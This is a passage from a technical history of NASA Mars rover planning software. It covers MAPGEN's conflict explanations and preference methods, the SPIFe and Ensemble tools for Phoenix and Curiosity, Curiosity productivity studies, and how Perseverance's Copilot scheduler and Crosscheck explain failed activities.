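The remaining part, MAPGEN's own orderings, is also the hardest to understand. The example contains only one of them. In a full plan, the chain might run from the picture to a sky measurement, then to a camera calibration, and then to the infrared reading, only because MAPGEN happened to put them in that order. The developers say that such chains can run through large parts of the plan while giving the user little information. They suggest replacing each chain with one statement about the activities at its two ends, for example that MAPGEN's orderings keep the picture at least 50 minutes before the reading. A TAP might well find that statement puzzling too, so the developers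 also wanted users to be able to expand any part of the summary to see the details.

A plan can also contain several conflicts at once. The Constraint Editor started with the first one it found, but during planning it might be better to start with the conflict that is easiest to understand, or with a constraint that several conflicts share. To do that, the software would first have to find all the nogoods, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the plan.

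### From explanation to advice

In 2006, Bresina and Morris added explanations to a research version of MAPGEN. They tested the explanations on the conflict in which a second X-ray measurement would not fit before a radio session. The nogood, the set of constraints that could not all be met together, contained 49 constraints under the mission's rules and 30 under Bresina and Morris's simplified rules. Combining neighbouring constraints from the same source reduced the 30 to nine.

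The software then split the conflict into what the new activity needed and what the existing plan allowed. To make room for the new measurement, the existing X-ray measurement had to start at least 8 hours and 39 minutes into the plan, but the rest of the plan required it to start within about 4 hours and 7 minutes. Of the existing plan's constraints, the message listed only the orderings MAPGEN had added, because Bresina and Morris expected a TAP to have the others in mind already.

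The software also recommended a repair, which meant removing activities from the plan because MAPGEN had no command for deleting an ordering. Removing an activity removed its orderings too, but MAPGEN might then add new ones between the remaining activities, and these could block the new measurement again. The software therefore listed every pair of planned activities in the nogood that could not overlap, and looked for a small group containing at least one member of each pair. Here the Mössbauer measurement was in both pairs, once with the existing X-ray measurement and once with the radio session, so removing it was enough. It was then rescheduled to follow the radio session.

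This kind of advice rearranges the plan without changing what the scientists asked for, so a TAP could try it without consulting anyone. But the advice can fail, and the software did not test it before offering it. Bresina and Morris argue that users learn about the problem by dealing with conflicts one at a time. That seems reasonable if most recommendations work, but much less so if a TAP has to try four of them during a shift. Bresina and Morris were still collecting cases from the mission to find out how often the advice succeeded. They had not run a user study because the possible participants were few and busy running missions.

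The method also covered only conflicts that appeared as soon as MAPGEN began enforcing a new activity's constraints. If an activity failed because every free gap was slightly too short, the software would have had to combine separate nogoods to explain why. Since all the nogoods concerned time, none could explain a failure caused by a low battery. Perseverance's scheduler later came with Crosscheck, a tool that, according to *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, gives reasons when an activity fails to schedule, including unmet requirements such as a stowed drill.

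### Preferred times

Scientists could enter an observation's requirements into MAPGEN but had almost no way to enter their preferences. For example, they could ask for three pictures of the atmosphere at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart, but not for the widest possible spacing. If the pictures could be taken at any time from 9:00 to 15:00, MAPGEN might schedule them for 9:00, 9:30 and 10:00, even though pictures at 9:00, 12:00 and 15:00 would show much more of how the sky changed during the day.

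The reference schedule could not express this preference, because it holds a preferred time for each time point separately and spacing depends on two time points. A TAP could raise the minimum gap to three hours, but three hours would then be a strict requirement. MAPGEN might leave out a picture when a gap of two hours and 50 minutes would have been fine.

The developers extended the Constraint Editor so that users could enter preferences about start times, end times and the gaps between activities. Each preference gives a score to every permitted value. Noon might score 10 for an infrared reading, with lower scores for earlier and later times. Improving one score often lowers another, so the software needs a way to compare whole plans.

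Morris and colleagues studied four ways of doing this. They give different answers for these invented plans, each of which contains the same three observations at different times:

| Plan | Infrared reading | Sky pictures | Panorama | Lowest score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 17 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 3 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

- The weakest-link method compares the lowest score in each plan. A, B and D tie at 4, and C loses.
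- The Pareto method rejects a plan if another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. A eliminates D in this way. A, B and C all remain, because each has some advantage over the other two.
- The utilitarian method adds up the scores and picks C.
- The stratified egalitarian method picks B. It prefers one plan to another if some "poverty line" exists for which the change helps at least one score below the line, lowers no other score below it, and pushes no score from above the line to below it.

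With the line at 5, B beats A because the score for the sky pictures rises from 4 to 6, while the panorama's drops from 9 to 6 but stays above the line. With the line at 4, B also beats C because the score for the infrared reading rises from 3 to 4, while the other two fall a long way but stay above the line.

Morris and colleagues call the weakest-link method "myopic" because it rates a plan by only one score. In their example, a rover makes two measurements, one lasting three time units and the other lasting one. The computer must be on during each measurement and should otherwise be off to save power. The computer's first period on cannot be shorter than three units, so the method gives the same score whether the second lasts one unit or three, even though one is better because it saves power. Their remedy is to fix the worst-scoring preference at its best possible value, set it aside,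 and repeat the process with the rest. They prove that this finds exactly the plans that are best by the stratified egalitarian method.

The calculation is fast if each preference has a single peak, as "close to noon" does. A preference for either early morning or late afternoon has two peaks, so it doesn't qualify. The procedure also returns a flexible plan, which MAPGEN needed so that planners could move activities by hand. Morris and colleagues show that the utilitarian method can also be fast for a narrower range of preferences, but their way of solving it gives one fixed timetable.

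The choice of method also affects whose observation gets a bad time. Plan C puts the infrared reading at a poor hour so that the other two observations can have ideal ones, and the people who asked for the reading might object. Adding the scores assumes that a 10 from an atmospheric scientist means the same as a 10 from a geologist. Only the Pareto method avoids comparing scores between people, and it leaves three plans to choose from. The team can calculate the best plan once it has agreed on how to weigh its members' wishes, but the scientists spent their meetings arguing about how to weigh them.

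The developers intended to use preferences to create a better first reference schedule and to choose better times after the search had finished. But choosing times afterwards cannot undo a poor ordering. They still had to work on the separate problem of guiding the search itself towards plans with good times.

### Drafts, frozen mornings and trade-offs

Users sometimes wanted to break a rule temporarily. For example, when swapping two observations by hand, it is natural to drag the first onto the second and then move the second away, but MAPGEN did not allow them to overlap even for a few seconds.

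The developers designed, but never built, an option for users to switch rules off and on. They also considered isolating the inconsistent part of a plan so that the rest would keep working. In 2006, Bresina and Morris described a "relaxed enforcement mode" that deletes MAPGEN's orderings, so a user can move activities much more freely, but still enforces the scientists' constraints. The tools for Phoenix and Curiosity later allowed violations while people worked on a plan.

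Users had also asked for a way to freeze part of a plan, which would have let a TAP add the afternoon's requests without rechecking a morning already agreed on. The TAP could instead pin the morning's activities one by one, but this took longer, and the TAP had to undo the pins if the morning changed.

The last group of requests concerned trade-offs. Bresina and colleagues list three questions that MAPGEN should have been able to answer:

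- What would have to come out of the plan, in order of priority, to allow more time for the arm or a longer drive?
- If a panorama does not fit as a whole, which parts of it do?
- What would have to come out or become shorter to make room for another picture?

A TAP could answer the first question only by trial and error. With ten observations in the plan, there are ten ways to remove one and 45 ways to remove two, and APGEN would have to simulate the battery for any that looked promising. An experienced TAP would try only a few, but might miss a better one. The second question was awkward because MAPGEN planned or rejected whole observations. People had to work out how to split one themselves, as they did with the microscope pictures in 2011.

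The developers could fix little of this during the mission. Some problems needed more research, and the mission's strict control of software changes prevented fixes to others. Bresina and Morris (2006) report in *Mission operations planning* that the lessons instead influenced the design of Ensemble, the new ground system for the Phoenix and Mars Science Laboratory (Curiosity) missions.

### Did the software come in too late?

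All these changes would have improved the tool that the TAP opened after the science meeting. Smith accepted in 2012 that MAPGEN had been quite successful, but thought this approach dealt with only a small part of the problem, because the software did not help decide what the rover should try to do.

Smith wanted scientists to use planning software while they were still making up their minds. They would respond to a specific draft plan by keeping the parts they liked, objecting to others and asking for a new draft. Smith argues that asking scientists directly about their preferences would probably annoy them and take too long, and that they may not be aware of some of their preferences.

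The software would need several new abilities for this. It would have to follow instructions such as "keep these three activities, but do the first before 16:00", or "don't do both of these unless there is energy left over". It would also have to offer plans that differed in ways the scientists cared about, and not merely by moving one picture ten minutes. For example, one plan might suit a team that most valued a long drive, while another might suit a team that wanted to stay and study the rock.

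Smith also wanted answers to harder questions than MAPGEN's nogoods addressed. The software can fairly easily explain why a heater is on at 9:00 by following the link to the camera that needs it. To explain why a plan leaves out the sky pictures, it may have to make a second plan that includes them and compare the two. The comparison might show that the pictures would delay the drive until too late in the day.

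The developers had already identified many of these needs. They wanted the software to provide explanations and answer questions about trade-offs, and they too suggested showing users qualitatively different plans. Smith thanks Bresina and Morris for their insights into rover planning, so the agreement partly reflects shared experience. The main disagreement is about who should use the software and when.

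The strongest evidence for Smith's view is that the TAP had to cut some of the scientists' excess requests after the meeting ended. With better estimates, the scientists could have chosen more of those cuts themselves. Clearer nogoods for the TAP would not have given the scientists that choice.

Time was the main obstacle. MAPGEN took half an hour per plan in the 2003 comparison, so the scientists could have seen four plans in a two-hour meeting, with no time left to discuss them. People evidently wanted planning help earlier in the day, as Smith thought, but the team's later use of skeleton plans suggests that a rough estimate met at least some of that need.

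The developers' narrower list was therefore a sensible place to start. If a trained TAP could not find out why an activity would not fit, scientists would have had even more trouble. But even if everything on the list had been finished, the scientists would still have chosen their goals using rough budgets.

Researchers have since built tools for the process Smith described. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) presents one in which a user selects some goals, looks at a plan that meets them and asks why it does not meet another. In response, the software lists the smallest sets of goals that cannot all be achieved together. Suppose a rover can do any two of a drive, a panorama and an infrared reading, but not all three. If the plan contains the drive and the panorama, the software shows that adding the reading would mean giving up one of them.

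This kind of answer resembles a nogood made of goals instead of timing constraints, so it is much shorter and easier for a scientist to use. But it leaves out the reason for the conflict, so the scientist would not learn, for example, that all three would fit if the panorama could start half an hour earlier.

Eifler and Hoffmann tested the tool on a small puzzle about delivering packages by truck. The six participants were planning researchers from one university group who knew the method but had not used the tool. Eifler and Hoffmann call the results encouraging but the study small and preliminary. They had to give each goal a point value because participants had no reason to care where the packages went. As they acknowledge, this contradicts their assumption that people's preferences are hard to express as numbers. It also meant the study could not test Smith's central idea, that people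 work out what they want by looking at possible plans.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users ask such questions in ordinary language. A language model translates the question into a formal one, a separate program calculates which goals conflict, and a language model puts the result into words. In a pilot study, people without training in planning often struggled to think of questions. They asked a narrow range and used the explanations less than intended, so the team added a component that suggests questions. Rover scientists would have a better idea of what to ask, since they know their instruments and have observations to defend.

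## Why did the tools for Phoenix and Curiosity make the software an adviser?

While the rover teams were still using MAPGEN every day, NASA was preparing two more missions to the surface of Mars. Phoenix, a stationary lander, would scoop up soil and frost in the far north in 2008, and the Mars Science Laboratory mission would deliver Curiosity, a car-sized rover, in 2012. Several people who had worked on MAPGEN helped build the planning tools for both missions. When someone edited a plan in MAPGEN, the software moved other activities to keep the plan within its timing rules. The new tools instead let people put an activity wherever they liked and then listed the rules that the plan broke.

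### Ninety days of watching people plan

Human-computer interaction specialists from NASA Ames had observed the rover teams throughout the ninety-day primary mission in 2004. According to Aghevli and colleagues, the specialists wanted to understand how the people and all the software together produced each day's plan and commands.

Moving the plan between programs slowed people down. The mission had built its process from existing tools, each with its own displays and data format. Scripts translated the plan from one tool to the next, usually in only one direction. A TAP using MAPGEN had no easy way to send an observation back if it needed a change that only the scientists' program could make.

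The specialists built a prototype of a single planning application and tested it with users before anyone wrote the real one. They then stayed on as equal partners in the development, meeting mission staff and engineers every week and running structured user tests. *The design of efficient ground software tools* (McCurdy, Pyrzak and Vera, 2006) presents MAPGEN as solid technology that suffered because its makers gave too little thought to how people would interact with it.

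Aghevli and colleagues give no counts of the delays or mistakes behind these conclusions. The observers spent hundreds of hours with the teams, so they could reliably report what frustrated people, but not how much time a better interface would save.

### What "more mixed-initiative" meant

The main conclusion of a 2006 paper co-written by John Bresina and Paul Morris was that the tools for Phoenix and Curiosity needed a "far more mixed-initiative flavor" than the 2004 mission had been able to deploy. A year earlier, Bresina, Morris and colleagues had presented MAPGEN as mixed-initiative planning in the original sense of the term, with a person and an automated system collaborating on a good plan.

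The papers agree that the people responsible for a plan must be able to understand and defend it. They differ on what the software should do between commands. In 2005, the developers listed constant enforcement of the constraints as one of the tedious jobs that MAPGEN did for the TAP. In 2006, this enforcement was seen as part of the problem when it moved people's activities without being asked.

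"More mixed-initiative" is an odd name for a change meant to give the user more control. If "mixed-initiative" means that a person and a program both change the same plan, the new design gave the program less initiative, because the program changed nothing until the user asked.

The record of how people used MAPGEN only partly supports the decision to make the software an adviser. Smith (2013), in *The Challenges of Interactive Science Planning*, lists plan editing and constraint propagation among MAPGEN's useful features, but says that people rarely used the automated planning. That rare use is a good reason not to build the next tool around a command like "plan all". It is a much weaker reason to stop enforcing constraints during editing, because enforcement depends on propagation, which Smith lists as useful.

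### How the adviser works

The new interface was SPIFe, the Scheduling and Planning Interface for Exploration. The planning engine behind it was Europa 2, the successor to the EUROPA engine in MAPGEN. A typical edit goes like this:

1. The user puts an activity anywhere on the timeline.
2. The interface sends the change to Europa 2, which checks the plan's timing.
3. The interface lists any violations, tries to explain what causes them, and can highlight the activities responsible.
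4. The user repairs the plan by hand, picks a suggested fix from a menu, or carries on working.
5. If the user selects "Fix Violations", Europa 2 calculates new times. It may also take an activity out of the schedule if it finds no other repair.
6. The interface marks every activity that has moved and shows the change, and the user can undo it.

In the earlier example, the panorama runs from 10:00 to 11:00 and the infrared reading from 11:00 to 11:45. Both need the mast and must finish by 12:30. MAPGEN keeps the panorama before the reading, so a TAP who wants the panorama at 11:30 can't drag its start past 10:45.

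In SPIFe, the panorama moves to 11:30 and the reading stays where it was, so they overlap by 15 minutes. If the software has the rule about the mast, the overlap appears in the list. The user can drag the reading back to 10:45, ask for a repair, which might make the same change, or ask the scientists whether a 30-minute reading would be enough. No hidden ordering restricts the user's changes, and the cause of the problem is visible on the timeline.

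Checking a plan in this way takes less calculation than keeping it consistent. Once every activity has a fixed time, testing a constraint of the form y − x ≤ b takes one subtraction. Suppose a camera must start at most 5 minutes after its heating ends. If the heating ends at 9:15 and the user schedules the camera for 9:40, the gap is 25 minutes, which breaks the constraint by 20. Each test is independent of the others, so a program can check a plan with ten violations as easily as a plan with none. MAPGEN could not leave violations in place, because EUROPA needed a consistent plan.

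Repairing a plan is harder. If the constraints contradict one another, someone still has to change a constraint or give up an activity.

Users could still choose something like MAPGEN's constrained move. In *Evolving from Planning and Scheduling to Real-Time Operations Support* (2010), Marquez, Ludowise and colleagues describe this option as a mode that prevents any move that would create a violation. They also say that SPIFe is "not a highly automated planning system", meaning that it doesn't give the user a finished schedule.

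### Why people needed to overrule the software

One reason was that people could agree to relax an operating rule in special circumstances, and the software would then classify the plan they wanted as invalid. Another was that MAPGEN users had wanted to work with drafts that broke the rules.

Aghevli, Bencomo and McCurdy write in *Scheduling and Planning Interface for Exploration (SPIFe)* that people often judged a constraint violation acceptable, sometimes because of a one-time exception but more often because the model or a constraint was wrong or incomplete. If the model requires 25 minutes of heating for a camera, for example, but the engineers have found that 15 are enough on a warm afternoon, a tool that enforces the model will reject a good plan with 15 minutes of heating. Nobody has time to correct and retest the model in the middle of a shift.

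The designers' other reason was the complaint that activities moved without apparent cause. MAPGEN's reference schedule kept these movements small, but even a small one can puzzle someone who has to explain it at a meeting. Aghevli, Bencomo and McCurdy adopted the principle that an automated system should not force decisions on the user.

Flight rules were sometimes waived and models were sometimes faulty, so people needed some way to overrule the software, but enforcement could still have been on by default. MAPGEN's developers had designed a switch for each rule, which would have dealt with both problems, but they never built it. The case for making the software an adviser by default therefore rests mostly on the complaint that activities moved without explanation, which is supported by what users said and what the specialists saw. Europa 2 left the choice open by letting an application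 turn individual flight rules on and off and switch between active and passive enforcement.

### What could go wrong

The drawback of this freedom is that a person can leave a violation in the plan. A TAP could not bring a MAPGEN plan to the approval meeting if it broke a timing rule in the software's model. A SPIFe plan could reach the meeting with such a violation, either because somebody had decided to accept it or because nobody had dealt with it.

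SPIFe handles deliberate exceptions well. The user can waive a violation and save the reason with the plan, where reviewers can read it.

Violations that people overlook are harder to deal with. If an error in the model produces the same false warning every day, people will get used to dismissing it and may eventually dismiss a real warning that looks the same. Aghevli, Bencomo and McCurdy don't say how many warnings people waived or how many of those waivers were mistakes. Later checks on the command sequences would probably catch many of these mistakes, but by then there would be less time to change the plan.

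### One application in place of a chain of tools

SPIFe was part of Ensemble, a platform that Ames and JPL developed together so that different teams could combine their software in one application. Each team supplied components, and all the components worked on the same copy of the plan. A scientist could look at pictures and mark targets in Maestro, a JPL component, then switch to SPIFe with one click to arrange activities. Nothing had to be translated between components, so people could use them in any order and go back when they needed to.

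Europa 2 ran as a separate service that took short requests from other programs over a network, such as to add an activity, list the violations or fix them. In Ensemble, the mission's application was at the centre and called on the planning engine. Aghevli and colleagues contrast this with the experiment on Deep Space One, where the central planning system called on other software for specialised calculations, such as how long an engine should burn.

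This made the engine easy to add to a tool and easy to remove. Aghevli and colleagues observe that, ironically, being easy to remove made the engine much easier to get approved. It also led to unplanned uses. The Phoenix tool had a "to do" list where scientists collected activities they might propose, and the developers realised that Europa 2 could work out the earliest possible start for each one, given the existing plan.

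SPIFe was later used for other work, including scheduling for the crew of the International Space Station. Its makers also developed the software underlying COCPIT, Perseverance's planning tool, according to NASA's *COCPIT Mars Perseverance Rover*.

### Phoenix, the first mission to use it

The Phoenix version, PSI (Phoenix Science Interface), combined Maestro and SPIFe with APCore, a JPL program for validating plans. Aghevli and colleagues write that the original design did not include Europa 2 because the mission had a tight budget and schedule, people saw a risk in automated planning, and APCore already did some of the same work. The team kept developing Europa 2 for Curiosity, showed it to the Phoenix mission, and eventually added it to PSI.

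Europa 2 had a small role on Phoenix. It had only the names of the activities, their start and end times, and the timing constraints between them, with no model of the lander. It could find and repair violations of those constraints. But it could not have detected a conflict between a panorama and an infrared reading that both needed the mast, unless a user had entered a constraint to keep them apart. Checks of that kind needed other software. APCore also modelled the lander's data, and another JPL program modelled its power and temperatures.

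Soon after Phoenix landed in May 2008, NASA described an early use of PSI. The robotic arm team asked for another observation, and the person assembling the science plan added it, positioned it and checked its use of resources within seconds. This person later used a graph of predicted temperatures to move the observation to a time when the instrument would have warmed up and settled. NASA considered this a significant improvement on planning at the start of the 2004 mission. It's a single example from the organisation that made the tool, but it shows how a person could act on a preference, in this case for a stable temperature, that no one had written into the model.

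### Taking the model from the mission's own dictionary

Europa 2 needed a model of the spacecraft to check flight rules as well as timing constraints. On the 2004 mission, staff kept an official list of what the rovers could do, called the activity dictionary, and a planning expert wrote MAPGEN's model separately by hand. That model was efficient, but it often did not match the dictionary or the models in other tools.

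When the developers examined the handwritten model, they found that it used only a few kinds of statement. Most of them said what an activity needed sole use of, what condition had to hold for it, or what condition it left behind. A simplified, invented version for three activities might look like this:

| Activity | Needs sole use of | Condition required | Condition afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
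| Deploy the arm | Arm | Arm stowed | Arm out |
| Take a microscope picture | Arm | Arm out | No change |
| Drive | Wheels | Arm stowed | No change |

A program can infer from these entries alone that a drive cannot directly follow a microscope picture, so nobody has to write "stow the arm before driving" as a separate rule.

The developers tested the idea by generating a model of the 2004 rovers from a simple description like this and running Europa 2 on archived plans. Redundancies in the generated model made extra work for the engine. Europa 2 was still significantly faster with it than the old EUROPA had been with the handwritten model, because the engine and the way the other software called it had both improved. Curiosity's team then agreed to include the necessary information in its dictionary.

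This prevents errors that arise when two descriptions of the same rover become inconsistent, though a mistake in the dictionary will still end up in the model. It also makes corrections easier. NASA Tech Briefs (2013) reports that the people who wrote Curiosity's dictionary could change an activity's definition, parameters or use of resources without a new software release. On the 2004 mission, changing a single character of MAPGEN had required a review panel.

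### What Curiosity's team actually used

In 2006, Aghevli and colleagues expected Curiosity to need planning technology the most of the three missions because it would carry more instruments. That year they delivered a prototype in which Europa 2 found and repaired flight-rule violations and worked out when the rover should be awake and when it should shut down to save power.

The finished tool was MSLICE (Mars Science Laboratory Interface), another version of SPIFe. *MSLICE Science Activity Planner for the Mars Science Laboratory Mission* (Powell, Shams and colleagues, 2009) describes how scientists could use it from their own institutions to search the mission's images, name targets and draft activities. It also says that MSLICE would "enforce" users' constraints and ensure that a plan satisfied all the flight rules, which sounds more like MAPGEN than an adviser. But the paper dates from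 three years before the landing, and several of SPIFe's makers co-wrote it, so they may have used "enforce" loosely or meant the optional mode.

*Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*, by Gaines, Anderson and colleagues, gives a more modest description from the mission itself. It reports that Curiosity's mission did "not currently include automated planning" for developing activity plans in 2016. Scripts placed the communication sessions from a table of orbiter passes, added the periods when the computer had to be on, and looked up how much heating was needed. The interface could lay activities end to end or snap one to the start or end of another. It also flagged plans that broke a rule in the activity dictionary, and people then fixed the errors.

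Gaines and colleagues don't name MSLICE here, but SPIFe provided these kinds of features. By 2016, the rule checking planned ten years earlier was in use and scripts managed when the rover's computer was awake, but automated repair was not part of the process.

The tools' developers don't explain why they made the software an adviser, but they cite the MAPGEN developers for the view that this sort of mundane help is often worth more than software that works out how to achieve complex goals. Curiosity's power supply may also have contributed. Its generator runs on radioactive decay instead of sunlight, and the team often had energy to spare, so fitting one more observation into the plan mattered less than it had for Spirit and Opportunity.

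### Where Curiosity's time went

That description came from a larger JPL study of why the rover often got less done than it could have. For the full report, also called *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*, Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2016) conducted 13 interviews with scientists, people who planned the drives and arm movements, and people who led the planning shifts. They also reviewed the plans, staff reports and rover data for every sol of three campaigns, each devoted to exploring one area or driving to a distant one.

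| | Pahrump Hills | Artist's Drive | Marias Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sols studied | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Distance driven | 152 m | 567 m | 130 m |
| Sols with significant progress | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Sols with unexpected extra drives | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Sols with little progress because the team lacked data after a drive | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Sols on which other problems delayed the campaign | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sols left nearly empty for lack of planning time | 1 | 0 | 2 |
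| Estimated unused time | 72 hours | 62 hours | 70 hours |

The rover made significant progress as planned on only 35 of the 67 sols. It had the energy and waking time to work an average of about three more hours per sol.

The study left out campaigns devoted to drilling and analysing samples, which involve different work. The reports also didn't record every activity people considered and rejected, so the researchers could not always tell what the team would have done with more time.

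Much of the loss came from what the team calls restricted sols, when the rover had to stay where it was because its evening data arrived too late for a new plan by the next Martian morning. Spirit and Opportunity had the same problem after their team left Mars time. In *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* (2017), Gaines, Doran and colleagues put the share of restricted sols at 41 percent for the whole mission. Difficult terrain was another major cause, since it cut drives short and made extra ones necessary.

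Better planning software might have helped the team with plans for several sols, which people did not have time to fill, but it could not have shown them what lay beyond a ridge. The team scheduled an average of 635 minutes of computer time for a sol planned on its own, 557 minutes per sol in two-sol plans and 541 in three-sol plans. Closing this gap completely would have given the rover 78 to 94 more minutes of activity on each sol of a multi-sol plan. This is an upper limit, because part of the gap came from missing data after drives and people also had to write and check the commands for any activities they added.

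A faster process could also have reduced the number of restricted sols, a point raised in the interviews. If the rover's data arrives at 13:00 and the commands have to leave by 22:00, a team that needs ten hours loses a day of driving. Shortening the process to eight hours would avoid that loss. Activity planning takes up only part of those hours, though, so even a much better planning engine might not have saved enough time.

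The people interviewed asked for more accurate predictions of energy use and activity length, and for a way to record the intent behind a request so that the next group would understand it. They also wanted the tool for planning drives to work better with the tool for planning activities. Ensemble's designers had set out to solve that kind of problem ten years earlier, but evidently had not fully solved it on Curiosity.

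Pahrump Hills had the lowest share of productive sols, yet the 2017 paper reports that the team generally found it the most satisfying of the three campaigns. Before the campaign began, the scientists and engineers could see almost the whole outcrop in one panorama and had worked out a route with planned stops. Gaines and colleagues think this plan kept people focused and let them see that they were making steady progress, even though the rover did less on many sols.

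## How does Perseverance's ground scheduler work, and how do people correct it?

In 2016, Curiosity's team still arranged activities by hand, and the software flagged their mistakes. When Perseverance landed in Jezero Crater on February 18, 2021, its team had a ground scheduler that could choose the times itself. People build the plan in COCPIT, a shared editor that runs in a web browser. COCPIT passes the plan to Copilot, the scheduler. When Copilot can't fit something in, a program called Crosscheck shows why.

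*COCPIT* (Deliz, Connell and colleagues) divides the work into planning and scheduling. People plan by choosing the activities, their settings and their constraints, and Copilot schedules by giving each activity an exact start time. For the first two and a half years on Mars, though, people chose most of the start times too.

### A plan that everyone edits at once

On earlier missions, people often had to ask whoever was sharing a screen to make a change, or edit their own copy of the plan and merge it later. In COCPIT, scientists and engineers in North America and Europe work on the same plan and see each other's edits immediately. The mission had made remote work a priority, which became very important when the pandemic kept most of the team away from JPL from the start.

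A user's role determines what they may edit. An instrument specialist can change the settings and expected duration of that instrument's activities. A few users can also add activities, change the timing and lock the plan after the final review. Users pick their role from a menu on an honour system, because many have more than one role.

People usually start a plan with ready-made groups of activities from a library, and the order of the steps inside each group is already fixed. Other staff maintain a look-ahead plan for the next three to five sols, and at the end of each shift they "tear off" the next sol or sols for tactical planning. This does a similar job to the skeleton spreadsheets that the Spirit and Opportunity team used.

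A user can pin a block of activities to an exact time or give it a time window. A window can depend on the Sun's position, for example by requiring pictures to end at least an hour before sunset. Users can also make one block depend on another, for example so that the rover takes pictures only after a successful drive. COCPIT checks these constraints against each other as people edit. If someone lengthens a drive so that the pictures no longer fit before the next radio pass, COCPIT shows a warning and people decide what to change.

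### How Copilot builds a schedule

Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover*, describe a method with no search of the kind MAPGEN used. Copilot goes through the activities one at a time:

1. Take the next activity in priority order.
2. For each of its constraints, list the times when the activity could run without breaking that constraint. The constraints cover its time window, the activities it depends on, equipment it can't share, the state the rover must be in, data storage and radio sessions.
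3. Keep only the times that are on every list. If there are none, the activity fails.
4. Among those times, look for one when the rover can be awake and its equipment warm enough, with the battery above its minimum charge and the total power draw below its maximum. If there is none, the activity fails.
5. Fix the activity at that time, along with its heating and any wake-up or shutdown it needs, and go on to the next.

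Once Copilot places an activity, it never moves or removes it during that run. A ground computer could run a more thorough search, but JPL wanted Copilot to behave like a version it was building for the rover's own, much slower computer.

Step 4 takes up much of the work because the battery charges only while the rover sleeps. The rover's generator, like Curiosity's, runs continuously, but the computer uses more power than the generator supplies, even when idle. The rover therefore takes naps during the day, and Copilot has to schedule them so that each period of sleep and each period awake meets its minimum length.

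The ground scheduler also has to schedule heating. The considerations are much the same as on Spirit and Opportunity. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes longer warm-ups early in the day and warm-ups that activities can share.

The 2020 design treated every activity that people submitted to Copilot as mandatory. An activity's priority determined only when Copilot tried to place it, whereas in MAPGEN, priority helped determine whether an observation stayed in the plan. If Copilot couldn't place an activity, people were expected to fix the problem.

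Since Copilot can't go back, a bad order can make a workable plan fail. The developers proposed to set the order by rules of thumb and then improve it with a "squeaky wheel" method, named after the saying that the squeaky wheel gets the grease. In general, such a method builds a schedule in one quick, simple run, moves the activities that did badly up the order, and repeats the process to improve the schedule.

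It is less clear how much the operators used this. The technique for setting priorities simulates many ways the day might go, and *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) still described it as a prototype in April 2022, more than a year after landing.

### Three activities and one failure

In an invented example, people ask for a panorama, a drive and an infrared reading. The wheels need 40 minutes of heating before the drive, and the heaters stay on during it. The heaters draw so much power that nothing using the mast can run while they are on.

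| Order | Activity | Duration | May start | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Panorama | 60 minutes | 10:00–12:00 | Needs the mast |
| 2 | Drive | 60 minutes | 11:00–13:00 | Must follow the panorama |
| 3 | Infrared reading | 45 minutes | 10:00–10:30 | Needs the mast |

Copilot places the panorama first. Unless a user has given a preferred time, it aims for the start of the window, so the panorama runs from 10:00 to 11:00. Copilot also adds the wake-up and any heating the mast needs.

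The drive's time window and its dependency on the panorama both allow a start at 11:00. But the wheel heaters would then have to come on at 10:20, during the panorama, which would exceed the power limit. The earliest the drive can run is from 11:40 to 12:40, with heating from 11:00.

That leaves the infrared reading, which must start between 10:00 and 10:30. The panorama uses the mast from 10:00 to 11:00, so a 45-minute reading would have to start by 9:15 or wait until 11:00. No start time satisfies both conditions, so the scheduler can't place the reading.

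All three activities would fit in a different order. If Copilot placed the reading first, the reading would run from 10:00 to 10:45 and the panorama from 10:45 to 11:45. The wheels could then heat up until 12:25, in time for the drive to start before 13:00. The squeaky wheel method would find this schedule on its second run by moving the failed reading to the front. Without this method, someone has to notice the problem and change a constraint.

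### How Crosscheck finds the reason

Crosscheck first finds the earliest step at which the activity would have failed, by rerunning the scheduler with only some of the other activities. In the example, the reading fits when it is the only activity but fails once the panorama is in the plan, so the first failure step is step 2, right after Copilot places the panorama. The user can see that the conflict is with the panorama and that changing the drive wouldn't help.

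In a longer plan, Crosscheck finds this step by repeatedly halving the possibilities. If the 64th activity failed, for example, Crosscheck tries scheduling it after only about the first half of the others. If it still fails, the step is in that half, and if it fits, the step comes later. Six runs are enough, compared with as many as 64 if Crosscheck tried the steps one by one.

This shortcut assumes that an activity that fails after 30 others would also fail after 40, which isn't always true. For example, an activity may need the drill stowed, and two others could stow it, at steps 10 and 40. A test at step 30 might fail only because it didn't include the second one. Crosscheck therefore ignores such a requirement until the test includes every earlier activity that could meet it. Shared heating could also make the assumption false, because a later activity might warm the arm and leave enough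 energy for one that would otherwise have failed.

Once it has the step, Crosscheck looks for the smallest set of constraints that can't all be met. It checks each constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and stops when it finds a combination with no possible time. The reading's time window allows starts from 10:00 to 10:30, and the mast is free for starts up to 9:15 or from 11:00. No start time satisfies both, so Crosscheck reports the time window and the mast as the cause.

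Some conflicts involve three constraints. Suppose instead that the reading may start between 10:00 and 12:00, that the mast is free for starts before 10:30 or after 13:00, and that the reading must follow an activity that ends at 11:40. Any two of these conditions can be met together, but no start time meets all three. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* reports that no set of conflicting constraints was larger than three in realistic plans. With seven kinds of constraint, that means checking at most 63 combinations.

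These explanations are much shorter than MAPGEN's nogoods, mainly because Copilot has already fixed the time of everything it placed earlier. Crosscheck can report that the panorama occupies the mast from 10:00 to 11:00 without tracing the chain of constraints that put it there. But the message doesn't show whether the panorama could move. The user can find out by clicking on the panorama and checking its permitted times, which run until 12:00.

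### Choosing a repair

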